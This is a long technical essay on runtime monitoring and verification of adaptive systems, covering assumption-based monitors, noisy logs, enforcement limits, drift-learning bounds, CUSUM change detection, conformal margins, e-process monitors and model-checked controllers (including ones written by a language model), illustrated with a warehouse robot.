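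A monitor that checks a deadline also needs a clock. If it runs only when a request or an answer arrives, it may never detect that the deadline has passed, because a missing answer produces no event.

A monitor can't confirm "every request is answered within one second" while the system keeps running, even though the property sets a deadline. It can confirm a property that covers a fixed period. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses the property that an event a occurs within the first 10 time units and an event b doesn't occur within the first 20. The monitor can refute this property if b occurs before time 20 or if time 10 arrives without an a. Otherwise it can confirm the property just after time 20, but that verdict covers only those 20 units.

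### Verdicts that depend on an assumption

Without any knowledge of the system, a monitor must allow for every possible continuation of the trace observed so far. An assumption about the system rules some of them out. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) calls a property monitorable under an assumption if every finite trace that the assumption permits can be extended to a permitted finite trace that settles the property, meaning that its permitted continuations either all satisfy the property or all violate it.

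They apply this to the property "every request is followed by an answer". Suppose the system never answers again if a second request comes before the first is answered. Then the monitor returns "violated" after two requests in a row.

Suppose a warehouse robot's controller sends commands to its motor drive and waits for the drive to acknowledge each one. If no acknowledgement comes, the controller repeats the command. A drive that has missed one acknowledgement has failed for good. This satisfies the assumption. If c stands for a command and k for an acknowledgement, a healthy run is c k c k and so on, and a failed drive shows up as c c.

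Now an update makes the controller send commands in pairs to save time. The drive acknowledges both, so the trace is c c k k. The monitor returns "violated" at the second c. This verdict is wrong, although neither the drive nor the monitor's code has a fault.

A monitor can check its assumption as well as the property. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, add a fourth verdict, "out of model", for a trace that the assumption rules out. In the example, the monitor gives this verdict at the first k, one event after the false alarm. If the false alarm cuts power to the drive, that k never occurs, and the log is identical to that of a failed drive.

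The fourth verdict also can't expose every false assumption. No finite trace can contradict an assumption such as "the drive eventually recovers", so the monitor can rely on it for a verdict and never return "out of model", even if the drive never recovers.

An engineer can instead weaken the assumption to cover both versions. After c c, the monitor waits for one more event. A k means that the new version is running normally, and a third c means that the drive has failed. The verdict comes one event later but is right under either version. If the update can arrive in mid-run, the assumption must also permit a switch at any point. Suppose the monitor assumes that one version runs throughout, and the trace is c k c k c c k k. The opening c k shows that the old version was running, so the monitor rules out the new version and wrongly returns "violated" at the sixth event.

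A property can be monitorable under each of two assumptions but not when we know only that at least one of them holds. Henzinger and Saraç give an example in which the same event confirms the property under the first assumption and refutes it under the second. They prove that the property remains monitorable if the two assumptions never lead to opposite verdicts in this way.

Knowing more about a system can also make a property impossible to settle at runtime. Without assumptions, a failure would refute the property "failure never occurs, and recovery occurs only finitely often". If engineers prove that failures are impossible and add this as an assumption, they rule out the only event that could have settled the property. Henzinger and Saraç give an example of this form.

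A monitor that can't revoke "violated" is of no use after the first violation, even if the system is repaired. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta therefore let operators reset a monitor so that it judges the property from the present moment but keeps its record of the past. In their example, the property is "p never occurs" and the assumption is "p occurs at most once". The monitor returns "violated" at the first p. After a reset, it returns "satisfied", because the assumption rules out a second p. If an adaptation during the repair allows p to occur again, that second verdict is wrong, and the monitor returns "out of model" only when the second p arrives.

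### Missing and garbled observations

Assumptions can also replace sensors. In the example from Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, suppose a is a cooling cycle of a motor, b is overheating, and time is measured in minutes. The assumption is that the motor doesn't overheat in its first minute or within ten minutes of a cooling cycle. The monitor has no temperature sensor, and its clock is inexact. It has detected one cooling cycle at minute 0, one between minutes 6 and 7, and one between minutes 15 and 16.

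From these observations, the monitor can return "satisfied" at minute 16 for the requirement that the motor stays cool for 20 minutes. The first cycle covers minutes 0 to 10. The second starts by minute 7 and lasts until at least minute 16, and the third starts by minute 16 and lasts until at least minute 25.

Now suppose the robot starts carrying heavier pallets, and the motor overheats at minute 12. With a temperature sensor, the monitor would return "out of model" at once. Without one, the monitor still returns "satisfied" at minute 16, because nothing in the trace contradicts the assumption.

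Records can also go wrong on their way to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, the NASA mission that includes the Curiosity rover, sometimes arrive out of order, and that dropped telemetry from unmanned aircraft has forced engineers to tune monitors by hand. The paper models four kinds of noise: a record may be lost, repeated, corrupted or swapped with its neighbour. For a given kind of noise, it examines which properties are immune and when monitoring a property over the noisy channel reliably shows whether it is true.

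The effect of noisy records on a monitor's verdict depends on both the property and the kind of noise. For "no request gets more than three attempts", lost records can hide a fourth attempt but can't create one, so the monitor may miss violations but any violation it reports is real. Repeated records can make three attempts look like four but can't hide a fourth, so the monitor may report false violations but won't miss real ones. Swapped records don't affect the verdict on this property if each includes its request number, because the monitor only counts attempts. But for "no retry comes before a failure", a swap can make a correct client look faulty. Corrupted records can cause both missed and false violations.

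In the logic of Ferguson and colleagues, a trustworthy verdict must hold for every trace the sensor might have sent, given what the monitor received, and for every way the execution might continue. They prove that the two checks can be done in either order, because noise affects only the past, not the future. A monitor can therefore compute the verdict for each trace that might have been sent and report a definite one only if they all agree.

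The same method works for measurement error. The robot's stopping property requires it to stop within 1 metre when braking from 2 m/s. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 cm, the monitor reports a violation only for readings above 1.03 m and a success only for readings below 0.97 m. Readings in between are inconclusive.

The noise model is an assumption, and adaptation can make it false. If a logging program sometimes repeats records but never loses them, a log with only three records shows that there was no fourth attempt. If an update makes the program drop records under heavy load, three records no longer rule out a fourth attempt. Retries add to the load, so the log becomes unreliable when the client is most likely to be retrying.

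### What the system could have done

Some requirements concern what a system can do as well as what it did. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, consider the requirement that, in its initial state, a server must not be able to both receive a query and close the connection. A run that begins with a query shows that the server can receive one, but not whether it could have closed the connection instead. No single run can refute the requirement, but two runs can if one begins with a query and the other with a close.

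Sometimes two runs aren't enough to refute a requirement. Suppose the requirement is that after receiving a query, a server that can answer it must not be able to allocate more memory instead. One run shows a query and then an answer, and another shows a query and then an allocation. Together they refute the requirement only if receiving a query always leads to the same state. Otherwise, the server may have made an internal choice and reached a different state in each run. Achilleos and colleagues let engineers declare which actions always lead to the same state, and show how to work out from the form of a requirement how many runs a monitor needs.

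Logicians call a requirement on a set of traces a hyperproperty. Information flow is the standard example. Schneider explains that whether the value of y reveals the value of x depends on the values y takes in other possible executions. Determinism, the requirement that the same inputs always give the same outputs, is also a hyperproperty. Refuting it takes two executions, so a monitor can't check predictability in this strict sense on one trace.

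Adaptation makes it hard to collect the extra executions. If version 1 of the server begins with a query and version 2 begins with a close, each version may still meet the requirement, since it may be unable to begin the other way. The same difficulty arises without a new release whenever a system learns between runs. After a day's work, the warehouse robot has a new estimate of its brakes, so its second run starts from a different state than its first. The AWS client may retry a failed request in the morning and give up on an identical one in the afternoon because its retry budget has run out. This difference refutes determinism only if the budget isn't counted as an input.

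*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) distinguishes monitors that follow a fixed number of runs in parallel, one step at a time, from monitors that read finished runs one after another. For an adaptive system, parallel runs are safer evidence if engineers start all the copies from the same saved state and stop them from adapting during the comparison. Runs read in sequence are comparable only if each log records the version and the learned parameters. Even then, the verdict applies to the frozen copies and may not hold after the system's next change.

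### Stopping, delaying and editing

The limits so far concern verdicts, but preventing a violation is harder than reporting one. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Many firewalls and operating-system protections work this way. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

A mechanism of this kind can't base its decision on later steps. If a program reaches a point where the policy fails, the mechanism must stop it immediately, even if later steps would put things right, because the program might halt before taking them. If the mechanism intervenes at all, it must also do so after a finite number of steps. Every violation of a policy it can enforce therefore shows up after finitely many steps, and no later step can repair it. Such a policy is called a safety property. Schneider's example is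 a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which the mechanism enforces by recording the first read and blocking every later send.

Not every safety property can be enforced. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. "No login within three time units of a failure" is enforceable because the mechanism can block logins until the time is up, even though it can't prevent the failure. "Every request is followed by a delivery within three time units" is not enforceable. After a request and three clock ticks without a delivery, the property has not yet been violated, and stopping the system there would also cut off executions that were about to comply. The fourth tick violates the property, and the mechanism can't prevent it. So a deadline that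 makes a response property checkable doesn't make it enforceable by stopping the system.

Basin and colleagues prove that a mechanism can enforce a policy only if every violation results from an action the mechanism can prevent. When a finite-state machine describes the policy, a program can decide whether the policy is enforceable, though this may take a great deal of computation. When the policy needs a context-free grammar, which is more expressive, no program can decide this in every case.

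Later researchers also let monitors insert, suppress and delay actions, which allows them to enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor can enforce "every request is eventually answered" by holding each request back until an answer is ready and then releasing the two together. If no answer ever comes, the request never appears in the output, so the output trace satisfies the property even though the person who sent the request is still waiting. The method also assumes that the program can continue while the monitor holds its actions. A program that needs the result of a held action before its next step will stop.

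Adaptations are often easy to delay. A new value of the robot's braking estimate b is only a number in memory, so the monitor can keep it there while it runs checks. Delaying a higher estimate makes the robot slightly less efficient, because it keeps more clearance than it needs, but delaying a lower one is dangerous, because the robot continues to keep too little.

A monitor has much less room to correct physical actions, because a collision can't be undone the way a database transaction can. If the monitor holds each command for 0.1 seconds while checking it, the warehouse robot at 2 m/s can take twice as long to react and needs 1.63 m of clearance instead of 1.31 m. Terminating the system isn't a simple solution either, because a robot without power keeps rolling and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The monitor has to substitute a safe action, such as handing over to a fallback controller.

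Enforcement in a physical system therefore has to act on commands, early enough for the system to respond. The monitor can block any command to accelerate when a robot's clearance from a shelf is below the required distance, but it can't block the collision itself. If that distance is based on too high an estimate of how hard the robot can brake, the robot can still hit the shelf even when the monitor enforces its rule on every command.

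## Proofs about learning and detecting change under drift

The warehouse robot estimates its braking from past stops. Each stop gives a noisy measurement, and the brakes wear a little between stops, so older measurements describe less worn brakes. Mathematicians have proved how accurate such an estimate can be, how soon a test can detect a change, and which changes a monitor can never detect if it doesn't observe outcomes.

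### Why old data stops helping

Suppose a program estimates a quantity by averaging its last n readings. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the quantity moves by 0.001 per step in one direction. Averaging shrinks the random error to 1/√n. But the readings in the average are about n/2 steps old, so the average lags behind the present value by about 0.0005n. Together the two errors come to about

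1/√n + 0.0005n.

The total error is 0.32 with 10 readings, nearly all of it from noise, and 0.53 with 1,000 readings, nearly all of it from lag. It is smallest at n = 100, where noise contributes 0.1 and lag contributes 0.05, for a total of 0.15. A program with ten years of records therefore gains nothing from using readings older than the latest 100.

For noise σ and drift Δ per step, the best window is (σ/Δ)^(2/3) readings, which gives an error of 1.5(σ²Δ)^(1/3). At the same noise level, halving the error requires drift eight times slower. If each stop gives the robot's braking deceleration to within 0.1 m/s² and the brakes fade by 0.0001 m/s² per stop, the best window is 100 stops and the error is 0.015 m/s².

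If the engineers knew that the quantity moves in a straight line, a program could do better by fitting a line to all the data. Without such knowledge, no method can get below the floor. For example, the quantity may always have been 0, or it may have been 0 until 100 steps ago and then risen by 0.001 per step to 0.1. Readings older than 100 steps don't help distinguish the two cases. The last 100 readings differ so little that, with normally distributed noise, even the best test picks the wrong case about 39% of the time. An estimate less than 0.05 from the truth would identify the right case, so every method must miss by 0.05 or more at least 38% of the time in at least one of the two cases.

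Most adaptive software learns something more complicated than one number, such as a rule that predicts from speed, load and floor type whether a stop will end in time. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) asked how fast the true rule can change before a learner loses track of it. Their learner receives examples one at a time and predicts each label before seeing the correct one. The drift rate Δ is the largest probability that two successive versions of the true rule disagree about a random example. They measure the complexity of the rules by the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way.

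A rough argument gives the limit. With correct labels, a learner needs about d/ε examples to reach error ε. The true rule can move by Δd/ε over that many examples, and this must not exceed ε, so Δ can be at most about ε²/d. With noisy labels, the learner needs about d/ε² examples, and the limit drops to about ε³/d. With d = 10 and a target error of 1%, the rule may move by about one part in 100,000 per example if the labels are correct, but only about one part in 10 million if they are noisy.

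Helmbold and Long proved that for linear classifiers (halfspaces) and axis-aligned boxes, no algorithm can tolerate drift above a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. Barve and Long proved the ε³/d limit for noisy data in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996). In that limit, ε is the error in excess of the best available rule's, and the drift Δ is the total variation distance between successive distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The algorithms in both papers fell short of these limits by a logarithmic factor. According to *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), Long removed that factor for clean labels in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999). Long's result for noisy data, an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), is also tight.

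*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers labels that flip at random, each with a probability below some limit under one half. The error above the best rule's can still be kept to order √(dΔ), but the method that achieves this may need exponential time. For linear classifiers whose examples all keep some distance from the boundary, the paper gives a fast algorithm whose error contains a drift term proportional to Δ^(1/3). It also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that exponent if a conjecture about low-degree polynomial tests is true. A robot that has to relearn its rule within seconds may therefore have a higher minimum error than the statistical limits alone impose.

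All these results assume a bound on the drift rate, which engineers rarely know. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses the window without such a bound. It compares estimates from the last r and the last 2r examples, and keeps doubling the window until the two differ by more than the expected noise. In the averaging example, drift makes the averages over 100 and 200 readings differ by 0.05, which is less than the noise of 0.07 in that difference. For the averages over 400 and 800 readings, the difference due to drift is 0.2 and the noise is only 0.035, so the algorithm can detect that the older half is out of date. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error with the best window.

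Their proof requires independent examples. Ten readings from one bumpy trip are not independent, and a program that treats them as independent will underestimate its noise and may mistake a bumpy trip for drift. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) extends the theory to data whose dependence fades over time and to weights that decline with age instead of a sharp cut-off. The best weights again balance noise against drift.

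### How long it takes to detect a change

Under slow drift, a program should rely mainly on recent data. But a sudden change, such as a faulty update, makes all earlier data misleading at once, so the program has to detect the change and discard the data from before it.

The standard method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which Page introduced for industrial quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its modern form. For each observation x, the program computes the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of x before and after the change. It adds this to a running sum W, resets W to zero whenever W would go negative, and raises an alarm when W passes a threshold:

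W ← max(0, W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

Suppose 0.1% of the robot's trips fail, and the engineers want to know if that rate doubles to 0.2%. Each failed trip adds ln 2, or 0.693, to W, and each successful trip subtracts about 0.001. While the rate is 0.1%, W loses an average of 0.0003 per trip and stays near zero. After the rate doubles, W gains an average of 0.00039 per trip.

That average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the new distribution from the old one, a measure of how much evidence one observation gives for the change. For two failure rates p₀ and p₁, as in *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025), it is

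D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, founded the theory of the best possible delay. He judged a test by its average delay in the worst case, over all times at which the change might come and all data that might precede it. If false alarms may come no more often than once in N observations on average, the delay of any test is at least about

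ln N / D,

and the approximation becomes exact as N grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a budget. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence, and the limit on false alarms requires ln N units before an alarm. In that paper's application, text from a language model, one word fragment supplies about 3.5 units, while one robot trip supplies 0.00039.

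With one false alarm allowed per million trips, ln N is 13.8. Detection then takes about 13.8/0.000387 ≈ 35,700 trips, of which about 71 fail. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would need almost a year to make that many.

A threshold of ln N always keeps false alarms within the limit, but it can be much higher than necessary. If we model failures as a Poisson process, a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in about four billion trips, not one in a million. A threshold of 5.5 gives one in a million, and the test then detects the doubling after about 12,000 trips and 25 failures, or four months. Halme and Koivunen note that engineers can find the exact threshold by simulation, and that CUSUM with this threshold is the best possible test by Lorden's measure.

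Cutting false alarms to a tenth adds about 6,000 trips to the delay in either case. The size of the change matters much more. If the failure rate rises to 1% instead of 0.2%, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 980 trips. Pooling also helps, since fifty robots that receive the same faulty update collect 35,700 trips in a week. But if only one robot has worn brakes, the trips of the other 49 dilute its failures.

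A change takes longer to detect when failures are rarer. If the failure rates and the permitted frequency of false alarms were all a thousand times lower, the tuned test would still need 25 failures, which would take about 12 million trips. When each failure is a collision, waiting for 25 of them is unacceptable, so it is better to monitor a quantity that gives information on every trip, such as the stopping distance.

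The optimality proofs assume that observations are independent and that f₀ and f₁ are known. If the failure rate rises only to 0.14%, W still falls on average, because the test compares the old rate with 0.2%, and 0.14% is closer to the old rate. An alarm may then take a very long time. Failures can also come in clusters, and twenty failed trips in a row at a blocked aisle will push W past 13.8 although nothing in the robot has changed. The optimality criterion also gives every trip of delay the same weight. For damage that compounds, Halme and Koivunen describe a variant that adds a constant to W at each step. Poor proved this variant optimal for a penalty that grows exponentially with delay.

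### What inputs alone cannot reveal

CUSUM on failures requires data on which trips failed. Many programs get this data late or never, and their monitors check only the inputs. Such a monitor provably cannot detect relation drift when the distribution of inputs stays the same.

A monitor that reads only a system's inputs can do no better than chance at detecting a change that leaves their distribution the same. Suppose the mix of speeds, loads and floor types is the same whether the brakes are sound or worn, but worn brakes make stops longer. The monitor computes some function of those inputs, perhaps with random numbers of its own, so its output has the same distribution in both cases. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of days with sound brakes, it raises a correct alarm on 1% of days with worn ones, and more input data or a better algorithm cannot change this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance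 Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to mark the limit of its own method for risk-decision software. Lorden's formula gives the same result, since identical input distributions make D zero and the delay infinite.

The argument also covers some cases in which the inputs change. Suppose the robot starts to carry pallets heavier than any in its training data. Its braking model may or may not hold for them, and again the inputs are identical either way. The monitor can report that the loads are new, but not whether the model is now wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists several papers with formal proofs that nobody can predict a model's degradation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

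An assumption can make the problem solvable by ruling out one of the two worlds. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the mix of outcomes changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose 90% of failing machine parts vibrate, and 10% of healthy ones do. When 1% of parts are failing, 10.8% of all parts vibrate. When 5% are failing, 14% vibrate, so a monitor can detect the rise from vibration alone, before anyone inspects a part. But if 1% are still failing and a new floor makes 13.2% of healthy parts vibrate, the overall rate also reaches 14%, and the monitor will report a rise in failures that didn't happen.

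Other methods compare several models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, draw many plausible variants of a trained model and measure how often the most deviant one disagrees with the model's predictions. The method raises an alarm if that rate exceeds nearly all the rates on held-out data from before deployment. The designer sets the false alarm rate for when nothing has changed. The method is guaranteed to detect harmful change only under assumptions about how the inputs shift and how the true labels relate to them. It gives no protection when every variant makes the same mistake, as they all will about the brakes if no input reflects brake wear.

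*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a deployed model's error rate when only a few true labels are available. A second model guesses the missing labels, and a small labelled sample is used to correct the bias of the guesses. Suppose the error rate on a large batch is 3% according to the guessed labels, while on the small sample it is 2% according to the guessed labels and 5% according to the true ones. The corrected estimate is then 3 + (5 − 2) = 6%. It is right on average however poor the guesses are, although poor guesses make it noisier. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to construct an alarm whose false alarm probability stays below a chosen level, with no assumption about the kind of shift.

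The labelled sample still has to come from the same trips as the rest of the data. If the robot's log records outcomes only for completed trips, the correction misses the important failures, those that stop a trip. The alarm also tracks the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error delays it. After 1,000 days at 2% error, a jump to 10% takes 143 days to raise the average by one percentage point, even if the monitor has every day's true error rate.

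### Error margins under shift

A robot can also allow for its errors instead of trying to remove them. Conformal prediction does this by turning past errors into a margin. Suppose the robot has predicted its stopping distance 99 times and recorded each error. It sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest as its margin. If the errors, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 10%. This guarantee requires no model of the brakes and no assumption that the errors follow a bell curve.

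The 10% is an average over all trips. If one trip in ten carries a heavy pallet, the margin could fail on every heavy trip and never on a light one, and the guarantee would still hold.

Drift breaks exchangeability, because the latest errors come from a different source than the early ones. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so the 90% margin is 4.9 cm. If worn brakes double the standard deviation to 6 cm, the same margin covers only 59% of stops. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, because no event's probability can change by more than that. In this example the distance is 0.32, so the loss of 31 percentage points is close to the maximum. The margin stays the same, so the robot has to compare its predictions with its actual stops to detect the loss.

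Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes that comparison after every prediction. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, state its rule. The program keeps a working miss rate αₖ, which starts at the target α, and after each prediction k it sets

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + g(α − eₖ),

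where eₖ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. The margin is the value that a share 1 − αₖ of past errors stay within. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.009, which widens the next margin, and a success raises it by 0.001. If αₖ falls to 0 or below, the margin becomes unlimited and a miss is impossible. At 1 or above, the program gives no margin at all and a miss is certain.

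These two rules keep αₖ between −g and 1 + g, and adding up the updates gives the long-run guarantee. After T predictions, the total change in αₖ equals g times the sum of all the terms α − eₖ. That change is less than 0.91 in size here, so the share of misses differs from 10% by less than 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T. The difference is below one percentage point after 10,000 predictions, but after 100 predictions the bound still allows any miss rate. The proof assumes nothing about drift, and the bound holds even if an opponent chooses the errors.

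A long-run average also allows the misses to cluster. For example, 900 successes could be followed by 100 misses. The successes raise αₖ from 0.1 to 1.0 and the misses bring it back to 0.1, so the cycle can repeat forever at a miss rate of exactly 10%. This could happen if a long dry spell leads the robot to keep almost no margin, and the floor then gets steadily more slippery, so that each error exceeds all the earlier ones. A program that reads no data and gives an unlimited margin on nine trips out of ten and none on the tenth also misses 10% of the time, so even a useless rule can meet the guarantee. A larger g shortens the runs of misses but makes the margin fluctuate more.

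Wu and colleagues object that the rule does not account for severity, because eₖ is the same for a near miss and a crash. They replace eₖ with eₖ(1 + βc), where c is the severity of the safety violation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets its weight. With β = 4, a miss that leads to the worst violation lowers αₖ by 0.049 instead of 0.009. Assuming that prediction errors stay within a known limit, they prove bounds on the frequency and severity of violations, but only as long-run averages.

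When a robot's controller adapts as it runs, its predictions can be hard to check because the robot may have no sensor for the quantity its model predicts. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) address controllers that don't measure how fast the state is changing in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*. They score the combined effect of disturbances and learning error over an interval instead of at one instant. The resulting safety guarantee again holds in the long run, and they tested the method on a simulated quadcopter.

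### Betting against a hypothesis

A CUSUM test that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, and N sets how long this takes on average. Another family of tests limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a safety proof while the machine runs. The proof relies on a function B of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever leaving the safe region is then at most B's starting value. Cao and colleagues learn B from data, so it may lack the third property, or lose it when conditions drift.

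The monitor tests the hypothesis that B does not rise on average. It can be thought of as a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis at every step. Let δ be the change in B over the next step. Before observing δ, the monitor chooses a betting fraction λ ≥ 0, and afterwards it multiplies its stake by

E = 1 + λδ.

The stake rises and falls with B. With λ = 4, a rise of 0.05 in B multiplies the stake by 1.2, and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.8. The value of λ may not exceed 1/B, so the stake never becomes negative even if B drops to zero.

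If the hypothesis is true, δ is zero or negative on average, so E averages at most 1. The stake M is the product of all the factors so far, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. Statisticians call a process with this property an e-process. Suppose the monitor stops when M first reaches 1/α, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. The expected stake on stopping is at least p × (1/α) and at most 1, so p ≤ α, which is Ville's inequality. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its stake reaches 20, and a valid B will cause an alarm in at most 5% of runs, however long they last and however often anyone checks.

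The derivation uses no model of the machine and doesn't require the steps to be independent. It still holds if the controller adapts halfway through a run, provided that B stays fixed and doesn't rise on average under the new controller either. It would fail if λ were chosen after δ is known, because a gambler who sees the result first can always win. Cao and colleagues therefore compute λ from earlier changes only. λ grows when B has recently tended to rise and is zero when B has tended to fall.

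The 5% applies to each run, so a robot that makes 100 runs a day could raise five false alarms daily. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs at 5%, each run needs α = 0.05%, which means the stake must reach 2,000 instead of 20.

Lowering the threshold early in a run, when a quick alarm would be most valuable, weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Cao and colleagues prove that if a threshold fixed in advance is ever below 1/α, some evidence process that satisfies the hypothesis will cross it with a probability above α. With the early-alarm setting in their experiments, the guaranteed limit on the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

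Ville's inequality limits only false alarms. A monitor that always chooses λ = 0 satisfies the guarantee, but its stake stays at 1 and it never raises an alarm. Even with a better monitor, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises steadily until it reaches 1, the lowest value it can have outside the safe region. Since λ is at most 1/B, each factor is at most the new value of B divided by the old one. These ratios multiply to 1/0.1 = 10, so the stake never reaches the threshold of 20, and the machine can leave the safe region without an alarm.

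A single exit from the safe region is not enough to reject B at the 5% level, because a starting value of 0.1 already allowed a 10% chance of leaving. Cao and colleagues state that their monitor detects evidence against the certificate but does not predict entry into the unsafe region. An operator who needs warning of a collision also has to monitor the distance to the obstacle.

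## Guarantees from re-checking each change or switching to a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system responds in time, and engineers have two established ways to build in that response. In runtime quantitative verification, a program uses the system's logs to update a probabilistic model of it, then checks each proposed change against the model before the system adopts it. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs until a monitor hands control to a fallback controller. Both methods have proofs that hold even if nobody understands the change or the controller, as long as the model of the machine and its surroundings is right.

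### Checking a change against the latest model

*Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) describes a loop that observes the system, updates a model of it, checks the requirements and adapts the system. The model is typically a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to another. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the system meets a requirement, and the system adopts a configuration only if that probability is high enough.

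Suppose a program calls a remote service and each call must succeed with probability 0.99. The program can adapt by changing the number of tries it makes per call. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then n tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.9, two tries give exactly 0.99, so the checker approves two.

Now the service moves to weaker hardware and p falls to 0.6. The program estimates p from a log of its last 1,000 tries, 900 of which date from before the move, so its estimate is 0.87. Using this estimate, the checker computes a success probability of 0.983 for two tries, which it rejects, and 0.998 for three, so the program switches to three tries. The actual success probability with three tries is 0.936, so about one call in sixteen fails.

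The program needs six tries, because five give only 0.9898. As new tries replace old ones in the log, the checker keeps approving three until about 385 of the 1,000 entries are new. It then approves four, later five, and six only after about 994 new tries.

Adding a confidence interval does not help much. The 95% interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.85 to 0.89, and three tries pass the check even at the lower end. The interval accounts for sampling error, but the log is wrong because it is old. A log of only the last 100 tries would show about 0.6, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.7. To be safe at the lower end, the program would have to make seven tries, one more than it needs. As a compromise, Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq proposed in 2011 to give older observations less weight when learning such models.

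Fresh data cannot correct a model whose structure is wrong. Suppose 5% of calls fail however often the program retries, and the rest succeed on the first try. With two tries per call, every 100 calls produce 95 successful tries and 10 failed ones, a success rate of 0.905 per try. The checker's model treats tries as independent, so the checker computes a success rate of 0.991 per call and approves the configuration. The true rate per call is 0.95, and more retries cannot raise it.

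Calinescu, Gerasimou and colleagues (2017) write in *Using Runtime Quantitative Verification to Provide Assurance Evidence for Self-Adaptive Software* that the method provides "irrefutable assurance evidence that adaptation decisions are correct". This is fair for the calculation, which anyone can repeat, but the decision to make three tries was wrong even though the calculation was right.

The method also takes computing time and memory, which Gerasimou reports restrict it to small systems and to changes in configuration parameters. He reduced this overhead by storing recent results, computing responses to probable future changes in advance, and accepting a nearly optimal configuration instead of searching for the best one.

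### Checking controllers that a language model writes

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole controllers. In its main example, a robot on a grid must visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

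A large language model writes the controllers as short lists of rules, such as "make any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal and cannot slip into the obstacle's path". Before each run, a manager program builds a model of the new map. A model checker then computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of meeting each requirement, and the manager accepts a controller only if the less favourable bound passes. If the current controller fails, the manager tries the others in its library. If they all fail, it has the language model write a new one, and if that fails too, it postpones the run.

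In one case, the checker computed a probability of 0.793 for the current controller, below the required 0.8, so the manager rejected it. The language model's replacement reached 0.822. The guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is, because a poor model only causes more rejections.

Re-checking a stored controller took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds. Computing a controller from scratch for a single grid map took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored one. In a second test, a simplified game of Pac-Man, the manager postponed every game of length 25 or 30 because it never found a controller that passed, so the method does not guarantee that the system will do anything useful. It also assumes the 15% slip probability is correct, so a more slippery floor could make an approved controller miss its requirement.

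Postponing a run is safe only if the robot is standing still. If it is already moving at 2 m/s, a fallback has to take over.

### The Simplex architecture

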